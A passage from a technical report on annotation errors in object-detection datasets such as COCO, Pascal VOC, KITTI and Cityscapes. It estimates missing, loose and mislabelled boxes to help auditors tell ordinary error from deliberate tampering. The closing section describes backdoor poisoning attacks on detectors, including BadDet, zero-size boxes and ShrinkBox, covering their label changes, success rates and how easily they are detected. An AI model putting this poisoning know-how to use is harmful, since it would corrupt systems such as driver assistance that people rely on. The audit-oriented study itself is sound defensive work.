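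The two corrected sets change detectors' scores in opposite directions. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* reports that all fifty detectors tested scored higher on COCO-ReM than on the original labels, mainly because the sharper outlines no longer penalize precise predictions. Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors on COCO, and all scored lower on the new labels, which contain many small objects that detectors miss. The tests differ, since those on COCO-ReM scored outlines and Penquitt and colleagues scored boxes. A better score on corrected labels doesn't show how many boxes were missing before.

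The largest effort is Sama-COCO, which covers all 123,287 training and validation images. *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (Zimmermann, Szeto et al., 2023) reports that up to 500 annotators at a time worked on it over several months. They could keep, change or delete the original annotations, and quality inspectors sent back work that wasn't good enough. Sama-COCO has more objects than the original in 47 of the 80 classes, with an especially large increase for people.

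It is hard to turn this into an error rate. Sama-COCO's annotators were told to box individual objects up to a certain number per class and mark the rest as a crowd, but that number changed during the project to save time and money. They were also told to ignore objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. Some misunderstood this and deleted the existing annotations of such objects, while others left them alone. An auditor who compared Sama-COCO with COCO without knowing this would see many deletions of the same kind and might reasonably suspect tampering.

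Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well the two sets agree. They scored COCO's validation labels against Sama-COCO's as if they were a detector's predictions, then did the reverse. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the scores were 62 and 64 out of 100. Labels have no confidence scores to rank them by, so each result is roughly the share of boxes in one set that have a match in the other, multiplied by the same share in the opposite direction. If four in five boxes in each set had a match, the score would be about 64. The scores are averages over classes, so hair driers count as much as people, and Zimmermann and colleagues stress that neither dataset is better than the other. But the scores are low given that Sama-COCO's annotators could have kept COCO's boxes.

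In a smaller project, *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets* (2022), Ma, Ushiku and Sagara relabelled part of COCO. Penquitt and colleagues say its purpose was to study how corrected annotations affect detectors.

### The training images

A poisoner would alter the training images, because a detector learns from those. The most detailed error counts for COCO come from Penquitt and colleagues, who relabelled only the validation images. Sama-COCO covers the training images, but Zimmermann and colleagues report differences in outlines and numbers of objects and give no rates for missing, spurious, loose or wrongly named boxes.

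COCO-ReM gives an indication of how many objects are missing from COCO's labels. It replaced about 122,000 of the 860,001 original training outlines with 355,000 from LVIS, which raised the total by 27 per cent to 1,093,027. The total for the validation images rose by only 11 per cent, even though they also gained objects from detectors. The reason for the difference is unclear, but it may be how completely LVIS covers the two groups of images rather than how carefully COCO's workers labelled them.

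Nobody checked the training outlines by hand, and the automatic steps could introduce errors. If the Segment Anything Model failed as often on the training images as on the validation images, it left about 20,000 bad outlines in the training set. COCO-ReM also removed duplicate labels only from the validation images, so a training image may still contain an armchair labelled as both a chair and a couch.

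The training and validation images have nearly the same number of original boxes per image, about 7.3, and went through the same labelling process, so similar error rates are plausible. An auditor can therefore use the validation figures to estimate errors in the training images, although one batch of training images could have had a much worse team of workers than the rest.

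## How many boxes are missing, wrong or loose in Pascal VOC?

Penquitt and colleagues relabelled both the training and validation images of Pascal VOC 2012, so an auditor doesn't have to infer one set's error rate from the other's, as they would with COCO. Comparing the new labels with the originals, they found about 12 missing objects per 100 boxes, roughly a quarter of the COCO figure. But experts who searched a sample of the images found about 23 per 100, more than they found in COCO.

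### How annotators labelled Pascal VOC

The twenty classes are seven kinds of vehicle, six household objects such as bottles and sofas, six animals, and people. Annotators had to box every object of these classes, with a few exceptions in the written guidelines. Under the 2011 version, which lecture slides from Georgia Tech reproduce, annotators could leave out an object if they were unsure what it was, if it was very small, or if less than 10 to 20 per cent of it was visible and they couldn't tell its class. For example, a tyre on its own could belong to a car or a truck, so annotators shouldn't label it "car". The guidelines gave no pixel size for "very small" and left that to the annotator's discretion.

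CAM2's *Image Labeling Guidelines*, which a Purdue University project copied mostly from the 2007 VOC guidelines, include two more rules. If an image has too many objects to label, the annotator marks the whole image as bad, whereas COCO's workers covered the surplus with a crowd region. A box should enclose only the visible part of an object, not its estimated full extent, and can leave out a few stray pixels such as a car's aerial. According to dbcollection's *PASCAL VOC2012*, the documentation of a program for loading datasets, the rule about visible parts matters often, since 16,390 of the 31,561 boxes carry a flag for objects that extend beyond the box.

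Annotators could also flag an object as "difficult", and the competition's scoring then ignored it. About 13 per cent of the boxes have this flag, including 2,165 of the 15,774 in the training images. Penquitt and colleagues count these boxes in their totals. A copy of the training labels that leaves out the difficult objects has 2,165 fewer boxes than the full set, a larger number than the relabelling found missing from the training images.

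Everingham and colleagues describe how they kept the work consistent. All annotators worked during the same three to five days, and in later years annotators in different laboratories discussed unusual cases over Skype. Each remote site had experienced annotators to train the new ones. When a checker found a common mistake, the organisers posted it on a shared noticeboard without naming the annotator.

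There are several reasons to expect fewer errors in Pascal VOC than in COCO. Annotators had to remember 20 classes instead of 80, and the images have 2.7 boxes on average instead of 7.4. The second annotator also checked the whole image and could notice an object without a box, whereas COCO's checkers saw only objects that someone had already outlined.

### What the relabelling found

Penquitt and colleagues relabelled all 11,540 training and validation images, which increased the number of boxes by 8.6 per cent, from 31,561 to 34,262. They followed VOC's guidelines closely, so fewer of the differences should come from changed labelling rules than in COCO or KITTI. The table gives their counts under the same broader and stricter settings as for COCO, again relative to the original boxes.

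| Kind of error | All images, broader | All images, stricter | Training images, broader | Training images, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 3,654 (11.6%) | 761 (2.4%) | 1,835 (11.6%) | 383 (2.4%) |
| Loose box | 2,210 (7.0%) | 1,290 (4.1%) | 1,120 (7.1%) | 644 (4.1%) |
| Wrong class | 52 (0.2%) | 25 (0.1%) | 29 (0.2%) | 10 (0.1%) |

Pascal VOC's 5,717 training images have almost the same error rates as its 5,823 validation images. This gives some support for using COCO's validation figures to estimate the errors in its training images. The split matters little in Pascal VOC because the organisers only suggested it and let competitors train on both sets.

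The guidelines may have allowed many of the missing boxes. Of the 1,835 missing objects in the training images, 831 are less than 25 pixels tall. Raising the vote threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the 1,835 to 957, so almost half of the missing objects had the support of fewer than four in five voters. The guidelines allowed an annotator who was equally unsure to leave them out. They are less likely to have allowed the 383 omissions that remain under the stricter setting.

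The voters may also have accepted proposed classes too readily. In a test for this bias, the proposed class received 92 per cent of the votes on Pascal VOC objects when annotators could see the proposal and 85 per cent when they couldn't. The correction lowered the average to 88 per cent, so some doubtful objects probably still count as missing because voters accepted a suggestion.

Among Pascal VOC training objects at least 40 pixels tall, loose boxes outnumber missing ones by 780 to 597 at the lower vote threshold and by 644 to 383 at the higher one. Penquitt and colleagues describe missing boxes as the main source of errors in the dataset, but that is true only if smaller objects are counted too.

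The count of loose boxes is also easier to interpret here than in COCO, where one original box around several objects could produce several loose boxes. About 28,400 of the new boxes are neither missing nor loose, which leaves about 3,160 original boxes without a good match. Of these, 1,075 have no counterpart in the new labels. The other 2,090 or so correspond almost one to one with the 2,210 loose boxes. So roughly one in fifteen original boxes fits its object badly, or at least differently from the new box.

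### Boats, tables, chairs and people

The number of boxes grew most for boats, dining tables, chairs and people. The table combines the training and validation images.

| Class | Original boxes | New boxes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 999 | 1,177 | +18% |
| Dining table | 747 | 867 | +16% |
| Chair | 2,906 | 3,333 | +15% |
| Person | 10,129 | 11,473 | +13% |
| Potted plant | 1,099 | 1,206 | +10% |
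| Car | 2,364 | 2,589 | +10% |
| Dog | 1,541 | 1,522 | −1% |
| TV monitor | 826 | 798 | −3% |
| Sheep | 994 | 929 | −7% |
| Cow | 702 | 654 | −7% |

People account for half of the net increase and chairs for another sixth. No class grew nearly as much as carrots did in COCO.

These are net changes, so they understate the number of missing objects in any class that also lost boxes. The number of labelled birds rose by 14 per cent in the training images but by only 2 per cent in the validation images, so an auditor shouldn't rely too heavily on the rate for a single class.

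Penquitt and colleagues take the drop in boxes for cows, sheep and TV monitors as a sign that relabelling also removed or corrected inaccurate boxes. That can explain only part of the drop. Cows and sheep together lost 113 boxes, but in the whole dataset the comparison found only 52 wrong class names, and a manual review rejected only 54 original boxes as spurious. Even if all 106 errors had involved cows or sheep, they would not account for the loss. The new annotators probably overlooked some animals or could not agree on what they were.

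### Why experts found more missing objects

Experts searched 600 randomly chosen images and counted 2,072 visible objects. Of these, 18.6 per cent (± 1.7 percentage points), or about 385, had no box in the original labels. At the rate found by the comparison, 600 images should contain only about 190 unboxed objects.

Most of this gap comes from objects that both teams overlooked, which the comparison can't count. After Penquitt and colleagues restored the original boxes that the new annotators had wrongly left out, 7.2 per cent of the visible objects, about 150, still had no box. These are missing from both sets of labels, apart from a few whose original box failed the review. Adding them to the 190 gives 340, which leaves a difference of 45, only slightly more than the margin of error of about 35 objects.

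COCO also has objects that both teams overlooked, but there the experts found fewer missing objects than the comparison did. The difference comes from how many objects the experts counted. In Pascal VOC, they counted 2,072, while the new annotators had drawn about 1,780 boxes per 600 images. In COCO, the experts counted about a quarter fewer objects than the annotators had boxed in a similar number of images. Penquitt and colleagues don't explain this reversal, and their published figures aren't enough to determine its cause.

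The true rate of missing objects in Pascal VOC probably lies between the comparison's estimate of 12 per 100 boxes and the experts' estimate of 23. The comparison's figure is too low if every visible object counts. The experts' figure may be too high under VOC's own rules, because they had to consider every visible object, and Penquitt and colleagues don't mention an exemption for very small or barely recognisable ones.

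The experts found a larger share of objects missing in Pascal VOC than in COCO, and the margins of error don't overlap. This also weakens the case that VOC's careful procedure produced more complete labels than COCO's, although the comparison suggests that it did, by a wide margin.

### Wrong names and boxes around nothing

Wrong class names are rare on either measure. An expert who checked 200 original boxes found one (0.5 per cent) that was definitely wrong. Penquitt and colleagues report this as 1.4 ± 1.3 per cent, again giving the middle of the range rather than the observed rate. The comparison's 0.2 per cent falls within that range, so the two methods are consistent here, unlike for COCO. But one error is too few to tell whether the true rate is nearer to one box in a thousand or one in forty.

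Spurious boxes are just as rare. In the training images, 569 original boxes had no counterpart in the new labels. Penquitt and colleagues reviewed these by hand and accepted 546 as real objects. The 23 they rejected make up 0.15 per cent of all training boxes. In the validation images they rejected 31 out of 506. Of the accepted training boxes, 22 did not get a majority vote for any class. Counting these as spurious too would raise the training rate to only 0.3 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent or more in COCO.

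The review also found that the new annotators had left out about a thousand real objects that the original annotators had boxed. Restoring 994 of those boxes brought the relabelled dataset to 35,256 boxes, 11.7 per cent more than the original.

### An earlier audit of other images

*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* describes an audit of the 2007 test images, which are not part of the 2012 dataset. Matthias Rottmann of Osnabrück University is an author of both studies, so they aren't completely independent, but they used different methods. The researchers trained a detector on other VOC images and ranked about 265,000 places in the test images by loss, a measure of how strongly the detector's prediction disagrees with the label. They checked the top 200 by hand against VOC's labelling rules and counted doubtful cases as correct.

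They found only 23 errors, of which 13 were spurious boxes and 10 were wrong class names. Most of the other top-ranked candidates were correctly labelled objects that the detector had mistaken for background. Such objects produce a very high loss, so they pushed label errors down the ranking.

None of the 23 errors was a missing box, although missing boxes were the most common error the researchers had noticed while working with the images. They therefore repeated the check using only places with little or no overlap with an existing box. Of the top 200, 71.5 per cent contained at least one real error, and the researchers found 175 missing boxes in all. One test image shows several boats, but only two have a box. Boats are also the class that grew most in the 2026 relabelling.

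The audit checked only flagged places, so it gives no error rate, but it shows how much the choice of places affects which errors an auditor finds. An auditor who stopped after the first 200 would have concluded that the typical VOC error is a spurious box or a wrong name, although missing boxes are far more common than either.

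## How many boxes are missing, wrong or loose in driving datasets?

When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled two driving datasets, the number of boxes rose by 60 per cent in KITTI but only 5 per cent in Cityscapes. Neither figure is a fair error rate, because most of the objects missing from KITTI are in regions the original annotators skipped on purpose, and most of the Cityscapes images were never fully rechecked. Researchers have also checked parts of other driving datasets, but some counted faulty images or scenes rather than faulty boxes.

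### KITTI

The relabelling covered all 7,481 training images and seven classes, and raised the number of boxes from 39,597 to 63,348. Penquitt and colleagues left out an eighth class, "misc", because they found its labelling rules inconsistent. The table gives the errors under their broader and stricter settings, then the same counts without the "don't care" regions. Percentages are of the 39,597 original boxes.

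| Objects included | Missing | Loose | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, any height, probability at least 0.5 (broader) | 22,710 (57.4%) | 7,167 (18.1%) | 1,026 (2.6%) |
| Whole image, at least 40 pixels, probability at least 0.8 (stricter) | 961 (2.4%) | 2,174 (5.5%) | 479 (1.2%) |
| Outside "don't care", any height, probability at least 0.5 | 6,650 (16.8%) | 6,698 (16.9%) | 1,021 (2.6%) |
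| Outside "don't care", at least 25 pixels, probability at least 0.5 | 1,865 (4.7%) | 4,517 (11.4%) | 961 (2.4%) |
| Outside "don't care", at least 40 pixels, probability at least 0.8 | 397 (1.0%) | 2,112 (5.3%) | 478 (1.2%) |

About 71 per cent of the missing boxes are in "don't care" regions. Leaving out these regions reduces the number of missing boxes from 17,371 to 4,933 in Penquitt and colleagues' 5,984 training images and from 5,339 to 1,717 in their 1,497 validation images. It hardly affects the number of wrong class names, because the original annotators drew no boxes there that could be misnamed.

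The fourth row is probably the fairest way to judge KITTI's annotators, because it leaves out regions they skipped on purpose and objects less than 25 pixels tall, which KITTI's benchmark ignores when it scores detectors. It has 4.7 missing objects per 100 boxes, while the earlier study of pedestrians found 25 per 100 for that class. Penquitt and colleagues call missing boxes the dominant error in KITTI, which is true for the whole image, but in the fourth row loose boxes are more than twice as common as missing ones.

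The next table shows which classes grew. It covers the whole image, because the class totals are not available without the "don't care" regions.

| Class | Original boxes | New boxes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 28,742 | 46,984 | +63% |
| Pedestrian | 4,487 | 7,381 | +64% |
| Van | 2,914 | 2,929 | +1% |
| Cyclist | 1,627 | 2,312 | +42% |
| Truck | 1,094 | 2,132 | +95% |
| Tram | 511 | 580 | +14% |
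| Person sitting | 222 | 1,030 | +364% |

Cars account for 77 per cent of the net increase. The number of trucks nearly doubled, but part of that may be due to buses, which the new rules class as trucks. Penquitt and colleagues show a naming error in which KITTI labels what appears to be a bus as "misc" and the expert labels it a truck. Because the comparison leaves out "misc", it would probably count such a bus as a truck without a box, even though the original annotators had boxed it.

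The 18.1 per cent figure for loose boxes overstates how many original boxes fit badly. About 33,500 of the new boxes are neither missing nor loose, which leaves some 6,100 original boxes without a good match. Of these, 849 have no counterpart in the new labels, so only about 5,300, or 13 per cent of all original boxes, can be loose. Yet 7,167 new boxes are counted as loose. Some of these are probably overlooked cars that overlap a neighbouring car's box.

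In the comparison, wrong class names were more common in KITTI than in the other three datasets that the team relabelled. KITTI's classes are harder to tell apart, and the voters were sometimes split evenly between "car" and "van". An expert who checked 200 random boxes found five definitely wrong names, or 2.5 per cent, almost the same as the comparison's 2.6 per cent.

Spurious boxes are rare. Penquitt and colleagues reviewed the 849 original boxes without a counterpart. They accepted 594 as real objects and rejected the other 255, which make up 0.6 per cent of all original boxes. Of the accepted boxes, 146 did not get a majority vote for any class. Counting those as spurious too would raise the share to 1.0 per cent.

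### How reliable are the KITTI figures?

Experts searched 600 random images and counted 5,908 visible objects, of which 41.5 per cent (± 1.3 percentage points) had no original box. That is 71 missing objects per 100 boxes, against 57 in the comparison. The whole gap comes from objects that both teams overlooked. At the comparison's rate, the 600 images would contain about 1,820 missing objects, but the experts found about 2,450. The difference, about 630, matches the number of objects that still had no box after the team had restored the original boxes it accepted. Both figures include the "don't care" regions.

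*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), which is mainly about helping annotators review labels, also describes a smaller project that corrected 97 KITTI images by hand. The number of boxes rose from 566 to 955, or 69 per cent, close to the 72 per cent increase in the validation images that Penquitt and colleagues relabelled. Of the 430 added boxes, 425 are cars, mostly distant, heavily hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. The correctors removed 41 of the original boxes (7 per cent) and adjusted 494 of the others. Penquitt and colleagues rejected only 0.6 per cent as spurious, but the 41 removals include ambiguous labels as well as wrong ones.

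The two groups of images in the larger study differ more than expected. The training images have 55 missing objects per 100 boxes, and the validation images have 67. The number of vans fell by 5 per cent in the training images and rose by 24 per cent in the validation images. Penquitt and colleagues made the split themselves and don't explain the difference. The validation images may show busier streets, or the annotators may have worked on them under slightly different conditions. With this much variation within one study, an auditor shouldn't read much into a difference of a few percentage points between KITTI and another dataset.

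Three detectors trained on the original KITTI labels each lost more than half their score when tested on the new labels, with the best falling from 78.5 to 27.3 out of 100. Three others, which find objects from a written class name and had no special training on KITTI, scored slightly to considerably higher, with the best rising from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the newly boxed objects turned some of these detectors' false alarms into correct detections, while the detectors trained on KITTI had adapted to its original labels. If so, the trained detectors had learned to ignore the kinds of object that KITTI's annotators left out, whether by mistake or on purpose.

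### Cityscapes

Relabelling Cityscapes increased the number of boxes from 62,649 to 65,856. The combined error rates are 8.4 per cent for missing boxes, 3.8 per cent for loose ones and 0.1 per cent for wrong class names. These rates make Cityscapes appear to have far fewer errors than KITTI, but they mix two groups of images that Penquitt and colleagues treated differently.

| Images | Original boxes | Missing | Loose | Wrong class |
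|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (2,975 images) | 52,469 | 4,007 (7.6%) | 1,130 (2.2%) | 21 (0.04%) |
| Validation (500 images) | 10,180 | 1,242 (12.2%) | 1,255 (12.3%) | 64 (0.6%) |
| Both, broader setting | 62,649 | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,385 (3.8%) | 85 (0.1%) |
| Both, stricter setting | 62,649 | 2,229 (3.6%) | 1,318 (2.1%) | 56 (0.1%) |

Annotators relabelled the validation images from scratch, but in the training images they only added boxes and did not redraw badly fitting ones. The 1,130 training boxes counted as loose are new boxes that partly overlap an old one. Most of them probably mark overlooked objects beside or behind a boxed one, and should count as missing.

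The low rate of wrong names in the training images is also doubtful, because annotators saw the original name as a proposal when they voted on the class of each original box. People tended to accept proposals in Cityscapes, where the proposed class received 89 per cent of the votes when annotators could see it and 83 per cent when they couldn't. Wrong names were about 16 times as common in the validation images, where the proposals came from the new annotators. An expert found three definitely wrong names among 200 original boxes, or 1.5 per cent, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 4.3 per cent. That range includes the validation rate of 0.6 per cent but not the combined rate of 0.1 per cent.

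The validation figures therefore give an auditor the better estimate of the background error rate in Cityscapes, even though they come from fewer images. By these figures, about one box in eight differs noticeably from its object, and the original annotators missed about one object for every eight boxes.

These rates also reflect how Cityscapes makes its boxes. As in COCO, software derives them from outlines, which cover only the visible part of each object. If a new annotator guessed where a half-hidden car continued and included that part, the new box would differ from the original even if the outline were perfect.

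Bicycles make up two-thirds of the net increase in boxes. Their number rose by 39 per cent in the training images and by 59 per cent in the validation images. Cityscapes annotators can cover a crowded rack with a single "bicycle group" label, much like a crowd region in COCO. Penquitt and colleagues left these group labels out of the comparison but boxed the bicycles individually, so a rack of ten correctly grouped bicycles could count as ten missing boxes. They don't report how many of the new bicycles were originally covered by a group label.

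The number of cars labeled in the validation images fell instead, from 4,667 to 4,074. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the drop to doubtful objects that did not get a majority vote. Some of these may be real cars almost entirely hidden behind other parked cars. In that case, the original labels are more complete than the new ones, and the drop is not evidence of spurious boxes.

The training images show a similar loss, although annotators were only supposed to add boxes there. The comparison found 5,137 new boxes that were missing or loose, but the total rose by only 3,004, so more than 2,100 original boxes, about 4 per cent, must have dropped out, probably because voters could not agree on a class.

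To find spurious boxes, Penquitt and colleagues reviewed 454 original boxes in the validation images that had no counterpart. They accepted 242 and rejected 212. The rejected boxes make up 2.1 per cent of the 10,180 original boxes, more than three times KITTI's rate. The share rises to 2.4 per cent if the 33 accepted boxes that did not get a majority vote are added to the rejected ones. There is no such figure for the training images.

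Experts searched all 500 validation images and counted 11,594 visible objects, of which 11.1 per cent (± 0.6 percentage points) had no original box. This corresponds to 12.5 missing objects per 100 boxes, close to the comparison's 12.2. The match is partly luck, because the experts' total includes roughly 300 objects that both teams had overlooked. The experts must therefore have left out a similar number that the comparison counted as missing, and may have done so for some bicycles because they accepted a group label as enough.

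Almost half of the missing objects in Cityscapes are at least 40 pixels tall, compared with 5 per cent in KITTI. Cityscapes images are more than twice as high in pixels, so a distant car covers more pixels, and the difference doesn't mean that Cityscapes annotators were more careless about nearby objects. A 40-pixel minimum therefore excludes fewer objects from Cityscapes than from KITTI, so the two datasets' rates under the stricter setting are not directly comparable.

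### Udacity Dataset 2

The online school Udacity released 15,000 images, taken in daylight in and around Mountain View, California, for students on its self-driving car course. Roboflow (2020) reported that a hand check found problems in 4,986 of them, or 33 per cent. Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no box. In 217 images, or 1.4 per cent, nothing was labelled even though vehicles, pedestrians or lights were visible.

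Roboflow also noticed boxes around nothing, duplicate boxes and boxes that were far too large, but did not say how many. The company sells tools for building computer vision systems, so it had a commercial interest in drawing attention to bad labels. It reported its findings in a short blog post and didn't explain how the checkers decided what counted as a problem. Images with no labels at all are easy to verify, though, and Roboflow released a corrected version of the dataset that anyone can compare with the original.

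The 33 per cent is a rate per image, which can't be compared with the rates per box for KITTI and Cityscapes. An image counts once whether it has one error or twenty. If every image had eight boxes, and each box independently had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, about 34 per cent of images would have at least one error (1 − 0.95⁸). A modest error rate per box could therefore produce Roboflow's result. But errors tend to cluster, as the 217 images without labels show, and the same 33 per cent could then correspond to a much higher rate per box.

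Udacity did not dispute the errors, but told VentureBeat that it had made the dataset purely for education, had never claimed the labels were complete, and had not worked on the project for three years. A company called Autti had labelled the images using machine learning and human workers. Brad Dwyer, a founder of Roboflow, said the labels were particularly poor compared with those in other datasets he had seen. An auditor should therefore treat the Udacity figure as a bad case rather than as typical of driving datasets.

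### KITTI MoSeg

KITTI MoSeg contains 1,449 video frames from KITTI, with boxes around cars and vans. Software produced these boxes by converting KITTI's three-dimensional boxes into two-dimensional ones, tracking them from frame to frame and discarding those it could not track consistently. The dataset's errors therefore come partly from software, unlike most of those discussed so far.

Chan, Li and colleagues, in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, relabelled all the frames three times under different rules to test how much the rules matter. (They are not the team that described the BadDet attack.) The first set required a box whenever more than 20 per cent of one side of a vehicle was visible and the box was at least 15 pixels wide and high. The second required a box around every vehicle that a person could identify. Under the third, the annotator could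 only remove boxes, and only those that were duplicates, contained nothing or surrounded a completely hidden vehicle.

| Rules | Boxes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 7,459 | |
| Minimum size and visibility | 7,756 | +4.0% |
| Every identifiable vehicle | 9,530 | +27.8% |
| Removals only | 6,829 | −8.4% |

The removals total 630 boxes, or 8.4 per cent, although the paper's text gives 612, or 8.2 per cent. Both percentages are many times higher than the 0.6 per cent of spurious boxes in KITTI itself. The conversion from three dimensions probably explains much of the difference, because it can produce a box for a car entirely hidden behind a lorry. An annotator looking at the photograph would have no reason to draw that box.

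The 4 per cent increase under the first set of rules is a net figure. If the annotators left out all 630 bad boxes, they must have added at least 927 others, or 12 per cent of the original total. Under the rule to box every identifiable vehicle, the same calculation gives 2,701 additions, or 36 per cent. An auditor who compared only the totals would miss most of these changes.

Annotators also found the written rules hard to apply. Chan, Li and colleagues estimate that about 10 per cent of the labels were open to interpretation, for instance because nobody could see how much of a car was hidden. In the test images, the broadest rules produced 37 fewer boxes than the rules with a minimum size, although the broadest rules should always produce the most. The rules also allowed an error of 3 pixels, which can turn a box of 15 by 15 pixels into one of 18 by 18. The larger box has 44 per cent more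 area, and the IoU between the two is only 0.69.

### Lyft, Argoverse and other datasets with 3D boxes

In many newer driving datasets, annotators fit three-dimensional boxes to measurements from lidar, a sensor that scans the surroundings with laser pulses. They label short recordings rather than single photographs, so each object has a box in every frame where it appears.

Kang, Arechiga and colleagues found errors in 32 of the 46 validation scenes (70 per cent) in Lyft Level 5, a dataset that professional labelling companies had annotated (*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, 2022). One error was a missing box for a truck within 25 metres of the recording car. They gave up counting individual errors because there were too many, so there is no error rate per box.

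Kang and colleagues mostly looked for objects that annotators had missed the whole time they were in view. When they looked for objects that had boxes in some frames but were missing them in others, they found only one example across Lyft and a private dataset. This suggests that an annotator who overlooks an object in a recording usually overlooks it throughout. If a car stays in view for five seconds in a recording with ten labelled frames per second, a single mistake would then leave 50 boxes missing.

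Professional checking did not catch everything either. In one 15-second scene from the private dataset, Kang and colleagues found 24 objects without boxes. An internal audit of that dataset had also missed a motorcycle that was close to the recording car but hidden by other vehicles for all but a fraction of a second. These cases are weak evidence of how common such errors are, because the scene had already failed an audit.

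Boxes can also be in the wrong place because the object moved during the scan. A lidar takes about a tenth of a second to complete a scan, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time. If the annotator fits the box to points from the end of the scan but the label is timestamped at the start, the box will be too far ahead. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of error in Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, with boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place. For a car 4.5 metres long, an offset of 2.5 metres along the road reduces IoU to 2.0 / 7.0, or about 0.29.

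Most offsets were smaller. In Argoverse 2, their standard deviation along the direction of travel was about 0.45 metres, and an offset of that size would still leave an IoU of 0.82 for the same car. In MAN TruckScenes it was about 0.85 metres. Justo Miro and colleagues checked only ten sequences from each dataset, chose the fastest ones in Argoverse 2, and left out objects slower than 3 metres per second. They also measured the offsets against their own software's estimates of position, so some of the difference could be the software's error. But the original boxes tended to be too far forward in Argoverse 2 and too far back in MAN TruckScenes, as expected from the timing of the scans, which is an innocent cause.

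Evidence for other well-known datasets is thinner. Chan, Li and colleagues show a missing box and a box around nothing in nuScenes, and note that its published labelling instructions leave room for interpretation, but they give no error rate. None of the studies discussed here measured errors in the Waymo Open Dataset or BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, so it is unsafe to assume either is as good as Cityscapes or as bad as Udacity Dataset 2.

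The table keeps rates per box apart from rates per image or scene. The KITTI and Cityscapes rates use a vote threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Rate per 100 original boxes | Rate per image or scene |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, whole image | 57.4 missing, 18.1 loose, 2.6 wrong class, 0.6 spurious | Not reported |
| KITTI, outside "don't care", at least 25 pixels tall | 4.7 missing, 11.4 loose, 2.4 wrong class | Not reported |
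| Cityscapes, validation | 12.2 missing, 12.3 loose, 0.6 wrong class, 2.1 spurious | Not reported |
| Cityscapes, training | 7.6 missing; no full check for other errors | Not reported |
| KITTI MoSeg | 8.4 spurious, duplicate or fully hidden | Not reported |
| Udacity Dataset 2 | Not reported | 33% of images have a problem; 1.4% have no labels |
| Lyft Level 5 | Not reported | 70% of validation scenes have errors |
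| Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes | No rate; offsets of up to 2.5 metres | Not reported |
| nuScenes | No rate; examples only | No rate; examples only |

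## What would a poisoner change, and who is in a position to change it?

Published attacks on object detectors alter between 0.4 per cent and more than a fifth of the boxes in a dataset. They insert, delete, relabel or shrink boxes, and their designers disagree about whether an inspector would notice. Someone who downloads a tampered copy of COCO can compare it with the official one, but a company that has just paid for its first set of labels has nothing to compare them with, so it depends more on inspection.

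### What the attacks do to the labels

The four BadDet attacks, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022, make three kinds of change to the labels. One attack adds a "person" box to each altered image. Two others rename every object in the image "person" and leave the boxes where they are; they differ only in how they alter the pictures. The last deletes every "person" box.

Chan and colleagues tried the attacks on COCO and Pascal VOC with two detectors, and measured how often the trigger caused the intended error. Insertion worked 95 to 98 per cent of the time and deletion 55 to 80 per cent. Relabelling worked 62 to 88 per cent of the time on Pascal VOC but 47 to 63 per cent on COCO, partly because COCO has many small objects.

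*Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that makes a detector miss objects of any class. It keeps the annotation but sets the box's width and height to zero. This looks like a missing box when the annotations are drawn on the image, but a one-line search of the annotation file would find every such entry, because no real object has zero size. An auditor shouldn't rely on that search, though, since later tests found that deleting the boxes works about as well.

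Luo and colleagues measure the attack's success by the drop in the detector's score. On COCO images containing the trigger, three detectors scored between 53 and 55 out of 100 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 when trained on untampered labels, and between 14 and 22 when trained on the poisoned labels.

Three years later, *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) became the first attack to work by resizing real objects' boxes. It shrank the boxes of cars in KITTI. Some driver-assistance systems estimate a car's distance from the size of its box, so a detector that draws the box too small makes the car seem further away. Shahzad and colleagues aimed for an error of 5 metres. With one poisoned detector, the average error in estimated distance rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres when the trigger was present.

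To make a car look 5 metres farther away, a poisoner has to shrink its box by a larger proportion when the car is nearby. If a box's height and width are inversely proportional to the car's distance, making a car at 10 metres appear to be at 15 means cutting both by a third. If the smaller box lies inside the old one, the IoU of the two boxes is (2/3)², or 0.44. For a car at 50 metres, the same 5-metre shift means a cut of only 9 per cent, and the IoU is 0.83.

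Shahzad and colleagues report a success rate of 96 per cent, but their formula probably overstates the attack's success. It includes only predictions whose IoU with the shrunken box is at least 0.6, and counts a success if the predicted height is closer to the shrunken height than to the true one. For a car within about 17 metres, a correct full-size prediction would have an IoU below 0.6, so it would be excluded rather than counted as a failure.

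In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) changed the labels but not the images. In one version they renamed certain "person" boxes "stop sign", and in another they deleted those boxes. Some versions also altered the box of a second object nearby. They tested the resulting detectors on nine videos they had filmed themselves. The attacks that targeted only people succeeded in 95 to almost 100 per cent of the relevant frames on average, but the tests involved very few people and places.

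Two attacks from 2026 assume that the attacker controls the training as well as the data. *BadDet+*, by Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), relabels or removes one object per altered image and changes how the detector learns from its mistakes. *DETOUR*, by Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), assumes a malicious company that trains a detector and publishes it for others to use. In one experiment, they labelled every object in the altered images "person", as Chan and colleagues had done. Liu and colleagues report attacks that were 36.6 per cent more effective than earlier ones.

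There are also attacks that alter only the images and leave every box correct, so they need no cover.

### From images to boxes

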